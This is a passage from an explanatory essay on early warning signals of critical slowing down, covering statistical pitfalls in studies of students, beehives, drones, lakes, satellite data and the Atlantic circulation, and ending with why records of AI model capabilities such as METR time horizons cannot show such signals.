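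But a 25% change can be tiny on this scale. Each score was the student's result minus the average result on that problem, so most students' averages were close to zero. A student whose average goes from 0.04 to 0.05 has changed by 25%, although single scores range from about −1 to 1.

We can estimate how often this would happen to students who hadn't changed at all. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3, and students' averages had one of about 0.11. If we split a record of 178 answers into 70 before the warning and 108 after, the two averages will differ by roughly 0.04 by chance, which is enough to produce a change of 25% or more in nearly two thirds of students. The observed rate was higher, at 77.8%, and 29.2% of the changes were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so some of the changes were probably real. But students' scores also drift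 as they learn or reach harder material, and the study doesn't show that they changed more after a warning than at other times.

Reclassifying a false alarm can still be legitimate. Slowing down suggests that the present state is losing stability but doesn't show what will replace it, so a researcher could reasonably try to predict any large change. They would need to define "large" before seeing the results and apply the same definition to students who had no warning. If 75% of those students changed as much, the warnings would be nearly useless. The researcher would also have to claim to predict large changes rather than dropout. Such a warning would be of little use to a teacher who wants to know who is about to drop out, because it would also occur before a student improves.

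Proverbio and colleagues counted the alarms in surviving hives as false alarms. They considered a similar approach, which was to call these alarms correct signs of declining resilience because every colony becomes more fragile as winter approaches. They rejected it because a warning that applies to every hive doesn't help a beekeeper choose which one to treat.

Marten Scheffer, one of the ecologists who developed the signals, told Resource that a shift can never be predicted because chance plays a part in it. His group now speaks of "indicators of resilience" to avoid misunderstandings. This more modest claim is closer to the theory but harder to test, because a system can lose resilience and then recover without shifting, which leaves no event to confirm or refute the alarm. Experimenters can test it by deliberately disturbing the system and timing its recovery.

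### Why alarms fire when nothing follows

Checking autocorrelation as well as variance guards against false alarms from larger disturbances, but not from disturbances that change their timing.

The simple model of recovery assumes that every random kick is independent of the one before. Real disturbances often come in runs, such as a cold spell or a year of heavy fishing. Statisticians call this red noise. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, model it by letting each disturbance fade at a rate β, so that a small β means long runs. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the system is then:

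(λ exp(−βΔt) − β exp(−λΔt)) / (λ − β)

Suppose the pull λ stays at 1 and we take a measurement once per time unit. If β is 2, the autocorrelation is 0.60. If the runs become longer and β falls to 0.5, the autocorrelation rises to 0.85 and the variance, which is σ²/(2λβ(λ + β)), becomes eight times as large. Both increases are standard warning signs, but the system recovers exactly as quickly as before. An analyst would have to measure the disturbances separately to recognise the false alarm.

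This probably matters for the hives, because Proverbio and colleagues found that red noise dominated the temperature fluctuations in almost all of them, before and after the autumn drop.

Changes in measurement can have the same effect. Some of the sharpest jumps in the hives' indicators coincided with work on the sensors at the end of September, and an automatic alarm would have registered them as changes in the bees.

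Sometimes an alarm correctly detects slowing, but the transition ahead is smooth and harmless. More data won't prevent these false alarms, because the slowing is real. To judge the danger, the analyst needs independent knowledge of what lies beyond the transition.

### Why transitions arrive without an alarm

Some misses come from shocks and rapid changes that involve no slowing down. Saqr and colleagues suggest this explanation for the 11.8% of students who left without a signal. A student whose family moves house may stop practising overnight.

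A system can also slow down in a way that the measurements barely show. The section on hindsight described how the slow recovery may occur in one particular combination of variables. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen work out what happens when an analyst measures something that only partly reflects that combination. The measurement then mixes a component that is approaching a tipping point with others that remain stable, and its variance is the sum of the two parts:

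σ_X²/(4√μ) + σ_Y²/(2β)

Here μ is the distance left to the tipping point, σ_X and σ_Y are the sizes of the random disturbances that reach the measurement through each part, and β is now the rate at which the stable part recovers. As μ approaches zero, the first term grows without limit while the second stays constant.

Suppose the critical part starts with a variance of 1 unit and the stable part with 9, for a total of 10. Halfway to the tipping point, the critical part's variance has grown to 1.41. An analyst who could measure that part directly would see a rise of 41%, but the variance of the mixed measurement has risen only from 10 to 10.41, or about 4%.

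If the alarm requires a 50% rise in variance, the direct measurement triggers it 56% of the way to the threshold, but the mixed measurement doesn't trigger it until 97%. Using autocorrelation instead doesn't solve the problem, because the mixed measurement's autocorrelation is an average of the two parts' autocorrelations, weighted by their variances. If both parts start with an autocorrelation of 0.37, the critical part's rises to 0.49 by the halfway mark, while the mixture's rises only to 0.38.

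Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence that a system is far from tipping. This applies when nobody knows how well the measurement reflects the critical component. If earlier experiments have shown that the measurement responds strongly, the absence of a signal is somewhat reassuring. They also show that an analyst who ignores the stable component will overestimate the remaining distance to tipping, so the system can be closer to tipping than it appears even when the signal is visibly rising.

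Hive temperature may well be a mixed measurement of this kind. In several hives the temperature stayed steady while the number of bees fell, and in others the temperature fell while the number of bees held steady or grew.

### Experiments in which the signals worked

The best results come from experiments where researchers controlled the approach to the transition. In a laboratory study of water fleas, *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010), John Drake and Blaine Griffen reported that indicators rose before extinction. Some populations lived in worsening conditions and others in constant ones, a design that avoids hindsight selection.

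Stephen Carpenter, Michael Pace and their colleagues did something similar with a whole lake in Wisconsin, described in *Early warnings of regime shifts* (2011). They gradually added predatory fish until the food web shifted, and compared the lake with a nearby one that they left alone. Variance and autocorrelation rose in the altered lake before the shift. Weather would have affected both lakes, so the comparison makes it an unlikely explanation for the rise.

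This is strong evidence that people can detect slowing down outside a computer model or laboratory tank. It is much weaker evidence about error rates, because one altered lake and one reference lake can't show how often the signals would appear in undisturbed lakes. The team also knew what was changing and could measure the parts of the food web most likely to respond. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, a conference abstract on algal blooms, notes that researchers have rarely shown the indicators to work in the field, where many influences act at once.

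The drone experiment by van Beers and colleagues has more repetitions than either, with 247 flights of about a minute each, 50 of them with undamaged propellers. Autocorrelation was higher in a damaged flight than in an undamaged one with probability 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%. It rose wherever the damage was, and the rise remained largely significant under different window lengths.

The indicator also detected weaknesses nobody had introduced. Damage to the rear rotors raised the autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery was towards the back and made the rear rotors work harder.

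The figures probably understate what the method could do. Van Beers and colleagues damaged one propeller at a time but pooled the readings from all four rotors, because a real operator wouldn't know which one was faulty. Most of the rise came from the damaged rotor, so including the other three diluted it.

But the experiment did not test whether the signal predicts a crash. All 247 flights in the count ended safely. With some combinations of damage and manoeuvre, the drone lost control so often that the team completed fewer than five flights and excluded the failed attempts. The comparison shows that autocorrelation rises with damage and that more damage brings the drone closer to losing control, but not that equally damaged drones with higher readings are more likely to crash.

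We can roughly estimate what 0.59 and 0.76 would mean for an alarm. If the readings from damaged and undamaged drones followed bell curves of equal width, and the cutoff were set so that 20% of undamaged readings triggered a false alarm, the alarm would catch about 30% of readings at 10% damage and 56% at 15% damage. The true figures would differ somewhat because the readings from damaged drones were more spread out.

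### Rare transitions and repeated checks

Suppose a better signal catches 80% of transitions and gives a false alarm in 20% of cases without a transition. Someone uses it to monitor 1,000 systems, of which 50 will tip during the period, a base rate of 5%. The signal catches 40 of the 50, but it also fires in 190 of the 950 systems that won't tip. Of the 230 alarms, 40 are true, or 17%.

An alarm still raises the probability of a transition from 5% to 17%. The absence of an alarm lowers it from 5% to 1.3%, since 10 of the 770 systems without one go on to tip. Whether an alarm is enough to act on depends on how much harm a false alarm would do.

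The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how often systems tip. With the same signal, 80% of alarms are true if half the systems tip, 50% if a fifth of them do, and only 4% if one in a hundred does. Transitions are often far more common in test collections than in the world. In the honeybee study, four of the ten colonies collapsed. For a beekeeper with much lower losses, a larger share of the same rule's alarms would be false.

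To make half the alarms true at a base rate of 5%, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to about 4% without losing sensitivity. The developer could also require two signals to agree. If the signals were independent and equally good, 46% of the joint alarms would be true, but the pair would catch only 64% of transitions. Variance and autocorrelation from the same record are not independent, though. A single run of bad weather can raise both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

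Monitoring also involves repeated checks, and the chance of a false alarm grows with each one, just as it does with each alternative analysis of one record. Ten independent checks at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With weekly checks, the chance reaches 93% within a year. For the drone, Van Beers and colleagues calculated autocorrelation over windows of 0.6 seconds, and a one-minute flight contains about 100 such windows without overlap. An alarm that tested each window at the 5% level would almost certainly go off during a healthy flight. They compared the median over each whole flight instead, which avoids the problem but means waiting until the flight is over.

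Successive checks usually share much of their data, which lowers these figures. The overlap also makes waiting for two alarms in a row, as Saqr and colleagues did, less effective against false alarms than it appears. When the window grows by one problem at a time, an indicator that is unusually high after one problem will probably still be high after the next.

A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more transitions. If each of the ten checks has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 40% to about 5%. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a check that catches 80% of transitions at the 5% level catches only about 46% at the 0.5% level.

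## How long and how steady must a record be?

Stricter cutoffs miss more transitions because the indicator is uncertain. Each autocorrelation is estimated from a limited number of observations, so it would vary if the same system ran again under the same conditions. A longer record reduces this uncertainty by an amount we can calculate.

### The error in one autocorrelation

In the simple model of recovery, each observation is φ times the previous one plus new noise, where φ is the lag-1 autocorrelation. An analyst can therefore estimate φ by plotting each observation against the one before it and fitting a line, whose slope is φ. The variance of a fitted slope is roughly the scatter around the line divided by n times the variance along the horizontal axis, where n is the number of observations. If the observations have variance V, the previous observation explains φ²V of it and leaves (1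 − φ²)V as scatter. Dividing by nV gives (1 − φ²)/n, so the standard error of the estimate is about:

√((1 − φ²)/n)

If φ is 0.5, an estimate from a window of 50 observations has a standard error of 0.12. About 95% of estimates would fall between 0.26 and 0.74, which ranges from fairly quick to quite slow recovery.

Detecting a change takes two windows, and both have errors. Suppose the true autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The difference must then be about 2.8 times its standard error, so each window needs:

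n = 2.8² × (0.75 + 0.51) / 0.2² ≈ 250

With 50 observations in each window, the chance of detecting the same rise is only about 24%. With ten in each, the autocorrelation would have to rise by about 1 to give an 80% chance of detection. An autocorrelation that starts at 0.5 can't rise by more than 0.5, so no amount of slowing down would be reliably detectable with windows this short.

This problem is worse in the fold model, because most of the rise in autocorrelation comes late. In the earlier example, autocorrelation had risen from 0.37 to 0.49 halfway to the tipping point. Detecting that rise would take about 800 observations in each window. Once the system has covered 99% of the distance and autocorrelation is 0.90, about 30 observations in each window would be enough. A short record can therefore reveal slowing down, but probably only when there is little time left to respond.

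These figures come from a large-sample approximation, so they are only a rough guide for ten observations. Small samples also bias the estimate downwards, by about (1 + 3φ)/n when the analyst estimates the mean from the same data. With ten observations, a true autocorrelation of 0.5 would be estimated at 0.25 on average, and one of 0.7 at 0.39, so a true rise of 0.2 would appear as 0.14.

The bias can also make the estimate rise when the system hasn't changed. An expanding window, like the one Proverbio and colleagues used for their beehives, starts with few observations and gains more over time. If φ stays at 0.5, the average estimate still climbs from 0.25 with ten observations to 0.45 with 50. Analysts can avoid most of this rise by ignoring the indicator until the window is reasonably long.

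Variance becomes harder to measure as the system slows down, because neighbouring observations become more alike and each one adds less new information. With 50 independent observations, the standard error of the variance is about 20% of its value, but with 50 observations that have an autocorrelation of 0.9, it is about 62%.

### Overlapping windows

Analysts usually compare more than two windows by sliding one along the record. With 100 observations and a window of 50, moving one step at a time gives 51 autocorrelations, but the record still contains only two windows that don't overlap.

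*Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data* (2023), a study of the Amazon rainforest, points out that a longer window makes each value steadier but leaves fewer steps in which to see a trend. No window length avoids this trade-off, because the total amount of data is fixed.

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings measured how much overlapping windows affect Kendall's tau. They simulated stable systems and calculated tau for variance and autocorrelation, using windows half as long as the record. The values spread fairly evenly across the range, rather than clustering around zero as they should if tau were reliable. They also overlapped heavily with the values from systems approaching a tipping point. A tau of 0.7 from one short record is therefore weak evidence of an approaching tipping point, even if the curve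 seems to climb steadily.

### More readings or more time

Measuring more often helps when the readings are further apart than the system's recovery time. Yearly measurements of something that recovers within a week contain almost no information about its recovery, because each disturbance has vanished before the next reading. Once the readings are closer together than the recovery time, more of them add little information.

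The error formula shows why. When the interval Δt is short, φ is about 1 − λΔt and 1 − φ² is about 2λΔt. The standard error of φ is then √(2λΔt/n), and dividing by Δt turns it into a standard error for λ. A record of length T contains T/Δt readings, so Δt cancels out and leaves:

√(2λ/T)

The precision depends on how long the record lasts compared with the system's recovery time, 1/λ. To detect a halving of λ with 80% power, each window must last about 95 times the original recovery time, even with continuous measurement. In the example where φ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, even continuous measurement would only shorten each window from about 250 time units to about 150.

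Proverbio and colleagues simulated honeybee colonies, tracking the bees in the hive and the foragers outside it under random disturbances and a slowly rising forager death rate. They sampled the simulations at intervals ranging from a tenth of a day to 200 days. In a 365-day record, variance and autocorrelation fluctuated briefly but showed no lasting significant rise at any sampling rate. In a 10,000-day record, the rise in both became significant after about 1,600 days, provided the samples were less than 100 days apart.

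That is more than four years of data for a problem that can destroy a colony in one or two. The simulation also left out the seasons and red noise of the real hives, which make detection harder. Frequent readings in those hives couldn't make up for a record of only a few months.

### What Boettiger and Hastings could detect

The calculations so far assume that the analyst compares summary statistics. Boettiger and Hastings asked whether fitting a complete model would extract more information from the same data. They fitted two equations to each record, one for a stable system with constant λ and one for a system approaching a fold at a steady rate. They calculated how probable the observations were under each equation and took twice the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, a quantity called the deviance. A large deviance is evidence for the approaching fold.

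The second equation has an extra parameter and nearly always fits better, so a positive deviance proves little. To find how large it must be, Boettiger and Hastings simulated 500 records from each fitted equation and refitted both equations to each record. This gave them the ranges of deviance to expect from a stable system and from one approaching a fold. The more the two ranges overlap, the worse the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

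They did this for three records: a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas from Drake and Griffen's experiment, and an Antarctic ice core covering the approach to an ancient climate shift. The table gives the share of approaching transitions each method detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Record | Observations | Rising variance | Fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
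| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance did no better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time. The fitted models did much better, but with 16 observations they still missed two-thirds of transitions.

How fast a system is changing matters as well as the amount of data. The water-flea population was changing faster than the simulated one, so when Boettiger and Hastings tolerated a false-alarm rate above about 20%, they detected more transitions with its 16 observations than with the simulated population's 40. At lower false-alarm rates, they detected more with the 40 observations.

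The 100% for the ice core means that if the fold equation is right, a record like this would nearly always reveal the approach. It doesn't show that the equation is right, because the simulated test records came from the same equations that the method then fitted. Boettiger and Hastings call this a best-case scenario. They also interpolated the ice-core record to match an earlier analysis, while warning that interpolation adds artificial autocorrelation. The comparison still counts against rising variance, which failed even with the same favourable assumptions.

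### Variance at fifty settings

Variance may do better if the analyst looks at the shape of its rise. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, uses the fact that variance should grow without limit near a tipping point. If u is the changing condition and u_c is its value at the tipping point, the variance should follow:

V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

The exponent γ is 0.5 for a fold and 1 for several other kinds of transition. Masuda's method fits this curve and a straight line to the variances measured so far, and repeats the comparison at every new value of u. It raises an alarm when the curve fits clearly better than the line three times in a row. The fitted u_c is an estimate of the tipping point.

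In simulations of five systems, some repeated under harder conditions, the method detected 93% to 100% of approaching transitions. It raised no alarms in 100 runs of each of two systems that had no tipping point. In one of these two, the variance rose steadily and its average Kendall's tau was 0.87, higher than in any of the systems that did tip, so an alarm based on tau would have falsely signalled a transition.

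Locating the tipping point was much harder. Masuda counted an estimate as close if its error was at most a tenth of the distance from the starting condition to the tipping point. Between 21% and 91% of detected runs met this standard, depending on the system. The earlier the alarm, the more the method tended to place the tipping point too near.

The method also needs a lot of data. Masuda took 100 readings at each of up to 50 values of u, for a total of up to 5,000, and held u constant while taking each set. Other recent methods use even more, between 250 and 2,000 readings at each value. He did not test the method on real data, where there is little clear evidence that variance diverges near tipping points.

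The test for false alarms was also fairly easy. In the system with rising variance, the increase followed a straight line, which is the alternative that the method compares with its curve. Disturbances that grew at an accelerating rate would probably cause a false alarm.

### When the measurements change

In Masuda's simulations, only the system itself changed, while the conditions and the method of measurement stayed fixed. Real records are rarely so steady. Boettiger and Hastings point out that averaging over a sliding window makes sense only if the system stays roughly the same within it, yet the analyst is looking for evidence that the system is changing. The assumption is tolerable if that change is slow, but it fails if something unrelated to the transition alters the mean, the scatter or the method of measurement. A record free of such changes is called stationary.

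Switching to a more precise instrument can make a system appear to be slowing down. Suppose the true variance of a forest's greenness is 1 and its true autocorrelation is 0.7. An old satellite sensor adds random errors with a variance of 1. Because these errors are unrelated from one reading to the next, they lower the measured autocorrelation to 0.7 × 1/2, or 0.35. A new sensor with an error variance of 0.25 gives 0.7 × 1/1.25, or 0.56. The forest appears to be recovering more slowly, although only the sensor has changed.

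Long satellite records usually combine several instruments whose working lives overlap and whose errors differ. In *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series*, Smith, Zotta and colleagues (2023) found that merging their data can bias the inferred changes in resilience. Estimates for individual places remained reliable when the sensors were reasonably precise, but the bias was typically larger in averages for a region or type of vegetation. Averaging normally reduces error. The bias probably grew here because natural fluctuations differ from place to place and partly cancel, while a change of sensor affects every place on the same date.

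In the sensor example, the total variance falls from 2 to 1.25 while the autocorrelation rises, so an analyst who required both to rise would avoid the mistake. Rietkerk and colleagues show that this check doesn't always work. One widely used record of ocean temperature and salinity fills empty areas with the average for 1971–2000. The early decades have few measurements, so they contain long flat stretches. As real measurements replace these stretches, variance and autocorrelation can both increase. Both can also increase as a rising quantity passes the lowest level an instrument can record.

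*The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) examines how gaps and errors in a record distort its variance and autocorrelation. In a window of 50 readings, a single false reading seven standard deviations from the mean would roughly double the variance and halve the autocorrelation.

Several studies have used merged satellite data to argue that the Amazon rainforest is losing resilience. *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data* avoided the merging problem by using individual sensors, and also concluded that resilience had fallen. *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (2026) then used a method designed to cope with gaps, measurement errors and a shifting average, and could neither confirm nor refute the large-scale changes reported from the merged data. This doesn't show that the Amazon is safe, but the size of the reported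 decline clearly depends on how researchers prepare the data.

How steady the noise in a record is can matter more than how much of it there is. Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, simulated measles in a population where falling vaccination was making an epidemic possible. Some of the recorded cases were other illnesses that a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity had mistaken for measles. When the other illnesses occurred at a steady average rate, the best indicator worked about as well as with a perfect test, even if they were seven times as common as measles. When they came in large waves, as rubella does, every indicator's AUC was within 0.05 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

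### The dispute over the Atlantic

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north and returns cold water at depth, is probably the most prominent test of these methods. Fresh water from rain and melting ice could weaken it, and in some models it can collapse. Researchers have measured it directly only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes*, a review of North Atlantic research, cites an estimate that they need 29 to 67 years of these measurements to detect even a decline with 90% confidence. The record will reach that length between 2033 and 2071, and detecting a change in the fluctuations would probably take longer.

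In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 as an indirect record of the circulation. They found rising variance and autocorrelation, and forecast a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. An indicator alone can't give a date, so they assumed that the circulation is approaching a fold and that the condition driving it changes at a steady rate.

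Such a date is sensitive to small errors in λ. In a fold, λ² is proportional to the remaining distance to the tipping point, so under a steady change λ² falls in a straight line to zero. Suppose it has fallen by 30% in a century. Extending the line puts the tipping point 233 years ahead. If the estimate of today's λ could be off by 10% in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 130 to 550 years. Keeping the standard error of λ down to 10% would require a record lasting 200 recovery times, even with the right equation and perfect measurements.

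Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues made the wider objection in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024). They questioned whether past trends would continue, whether surface temperature in one region represents the whole circulation, and whether the analysis had allowed for changes in the number of measurements and in how researchers filled the gaps. When they varied the data and assumptions, the estimated tipping date ranged from 2050 to 8065. This shows that the original 95% range was far too narrow, because it was calculated as if most of the doubtful assumptions were correct. It doesn't refute the claim that the circulation is losing stability.

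Studies of simulated collapses differ on how much warning to expect. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated records that ended in a collapse with others that did not. The standard indicators had no predictive skill 200 years beforehand, and the two groups remained statistically indistinguishable until shortly before the collapse. Random disturbances or rapid change caused some of those collapses, and the slowing down that the indicators measure wouldn't precede them. The second result therefore partly reflects transitions the indicators aren't meant to detect, but nobody knows which kind of transition to expect in the real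 Atlantic.

In another simulated collapse, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the statistical signals depended on which stretch of the record they analysed. They proposed watching a physical quantity instead, the amount of fresh water the Atlantic circulation carries across the ocean's southern edge. In their model, this quantity reaches a minimum before the collapse. They concluded from reconstructions of the ocean's recent state that the circulation is heading towards tipping.

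Researchers still disagree about the warning itself as well as the date. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the warning. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) support it less directly in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*. In their simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show that the real current has been drifting north since 1993, and van Westen and Dijkstra treat this drift as indirect evidence that the circulation is weakening.

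By contrast, *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the Atlantic overturning circulation has weakened. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that recent work has identified new stabilising mechanisms, and that none of the latest-generation climate models assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed an abrupt collapse this century. The panel is less confident in that finding than it used to be. *The many shades of non-equilibrium and catch-22s of early-warning* (2026) questions whether even the simulated collapses are jumps between two stable states, as the forecasting method assumes. They may instead be slow, temporary responses.

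Evidence about the current's strength can't settle whether the statistical warning is right, because a circulation can weaken without being close to tipping, or lose stability before it has weakened much. The case for concern rests more on physical models than on the indicators, which add very little information about timing.

### When conditions change too quickly

A longer record would help with the Atlantic only if the climate stayed much the same while researchers collected it. The window has to last many recovery times, and the driving condition has to change very little within it. Both are possible only if the system recovers much faster than that condition changes. This becomes harder to satisfy as the system's recovery slows, which is also when the warning signal should appear.

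In *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) simulated a fold bifurcation and varied the ratio of the system's own timescale to the timescale of the change driving it. They compared runs that went 90% of the way to the tipping point with runs in which conditions stayed constant. Variance and autocorrelation were useful as warning signals only when the ratio was below about 0.1. With a badly chosen window, it had to be below 0.01.

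They then made rough estimates for parts of the climate, assuming that global warming changes conditions over about 50 years. The ratio was 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic circulation, 1 to 4 for the Amazon and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. All three are outside the useful range. More frequent measurements wouldn't change this, because the system can recover too few times before conditions change.

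Measurements from many places can sometimes replace measurements over time. If a forest consists of patches that behave almost independently, the variation between patches today contains the same information as the variation of one patch over a long period. In Clarke and colleagues' simulations, indicators based on this variation between places retained some skill up to a ratio of about 1. They failed when the whole system moved together, because additional readings of the same fluctuation add little information. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the approach suits forests better than ocean currents. But even for the Amazon, the lower end of their estimated ratio is about where the indicators begin to lose their skill.

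### Pushing the system or measuring in bursts

An experimenter can measure recovery faster by giving the system a push much larger than its ordinary fluctuations than by waiting for random disturbances. After a push of ten standard deviations, a single reading taken one recovery time later gives λ to within about 25%. Passive observation would take about 31 recovery times to be as precise.

The push itself may cause the transition. In the simulated population from Boettiger and Hastings's work on chance collapses, the standard deviation was about 40 and the rim of the well was 254 individuals below the resting state. A downward push of ten standard deviations would wipe the population out. Half that push would leave about 300 individuals, with a 13% chance of extinction. Matching the precision of the larger push would take four of these smaller ones, with a combined extinction risk of 43%.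 Adding individuals would be safer, but choosing that direction requires knowing which side the rim is on.

Disturbance experiments therefore suit systems that have spare copies or that people can restart. Researchers have to repeat them as conditions change, because one recovery time measures the present λ but not its trend. Where deliberate disturbance is impossible, researchers can instead use a natural shock with a known date, such as a storm or a drought, if measurements were already under way.

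Short bursts of dense measurement avoid years of continuous monitoring and make it easier to keep the measurements consistent. Suppose a system recovers in an hour while its surroundings change over several years. Four days of readings every few minutes would cover about 95 recovery times, enough for one window in the comparison described earlier. The researcher could repeat the burst at the same time each year with the same instrument and leave the system unobserved in between. For a system that takes a decade to recover, a burst covering as many recovery times would last 950 years.

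## Can the record of AI models show critical slowing down?

AI companies release new models every few weeks, and two organisations have compiled several years of these releases into records. Neither record can show critical slowing down, partly because both are too short. Even thousands more models wouldn't be enough, because the indicators measure how one system recovers from disturbances, and these records contain a single score from each of many systems.

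### Two records of AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

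*The Task Horizon* (Poleg) charts the longest horizon reached so far, using 26 models that METR has evaluated. METR added eight models to the log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* between February and May 2026 and none in the following three months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next large update, published in November. According to a report by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

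The second record is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. About 26 models set a new high score on it between March 2023 and September 2026, or one every seven weeks on average. At least one more has done so since. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named two newer models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, as the index's leaders.

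If we split 26 points into two windows of 13 and the true autocorrelation is 0.5, the estimate from each window has a standard error of 0.24 and could easily fall anywhere from about 0 to 1. The earlier example, in which autocorrelation rose from 0.5 to 0.7, needed 250 observations per window. Two windows of that size would take about 70 years to fill at one record every seven weeks.

### A different system at every point

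Successive models are separate systems, so if GPT-5 does unusually well on a test, Claude Opus 4.5 has no disturbance to recover from.

The most sensible way to apply the theory to these records is probably to treat the AI industry as the system and an unusually strong model as a disturbance from which progress returns to its usual trend. This assumes that something pulls progress back to the trend, and it requires the analyst to know what the trend is.

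Detrending removes the autocorrelation that comes from a steady climb, but subtracting a straight line works only if the true trend is straight. Suppose the scores of 26 successive models rise by a fixed amount each time, and that amount becomes larger halfway through. Subtracting a straight line leaves values that form a V shape, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.96. This would look like severe critical slowing down, although it comes only from the change in step size and the scores have no random fluctuations.

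### Records never fall

A list of record-holders leaves out every model that scored below the record at the time, including the models that would show a recovery.

Suppose a new model appears every month and the trend in scores rises by one point a month. When the trend stands at 10, an exceptional model scores 14. If the four-point excess vanishes immediately, the next five models score 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. If the excess halves each month instead, the next four score 13, 13, 13.5 and 14.25. The difference in recovery speed is clear after one month, when the scores are 11 and 13, but neither score is a record. A list of record scores would go from 14 to 15 after five months with fast recovery, and from 14 to 14.25 after four months with slow recovery. An analyst who saw only the records would have almost no way to tell which system recovered faster.

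The variance of such a list depends heavily on how companies time their releases. A year of improvements produces one large jump if a company releases them all at once, or four small jumps if it releases them in four parts. If companies switched from one schedule to the other, the variance would change even if their research continued as before.

Including every model can't restore all the missing scores, because METR doesn't test every model. It warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models. When it moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, and 11 of the 14 were record-holders. It left some models out because they had been far behind the best when they were released.

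Companies also don't release some of their models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that adding Anthropic's unreleased models to the public ones changes the apparent shape of recent progress. A public record therefore mixes changes in what companies can build with changes in what they choose to release.

### Related models and irregular releases

Of the 12 models whose old estimates METR listed in January, six were Claude models from Anthropic and five came from OpenAI. Models from one company often share training data, methods and staff. If Anthropic finds a better training method and uses it in three successive models, all three may score above the trend. The record would then show a long deviation because one advance appears in it three times. This is the red-noise problem again, and it also means 26 models contain less information than 26 independent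 readings.

Irregular release dates are also a problem because autocorrelation depends on the interval between observations. If a deviation from the trend halves every three months, models released three months apart would have an autocorrelation of 0.5, and models released one month apart would have 0.79. Companies could therefore raise autocorrelation just by releasing models more often. This problem is easier to fix than the others, since an analyst can use the exact dates to estimate the recovery rate λ. But the estimate would still rely on a record that omits most recoveries.

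### Tests that keep changing

In its January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the software that runs the tests. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because horizons grow multiplicatively, it makes sense to compare them in doublings, and the 57% fall is larger than one doubling. METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its trend since 2019 combines old estimates for those models with new estimates for later ones.

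In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in regularisation, a setting that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less, so it changed the shape of the record as well as its level.

The measurements also become less precise as models improve. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about 2.1 doublings. Understanding AI gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, or about 3.7 doublings. If these widths reflect the size of the error, the error's variance roughly tripled between the two models. The scatter between models would rise by less, because they all attempt the same tasks and so share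 some of the error. Even so, an alarm based on variance could easily go off because METR was running out of hard tasks.

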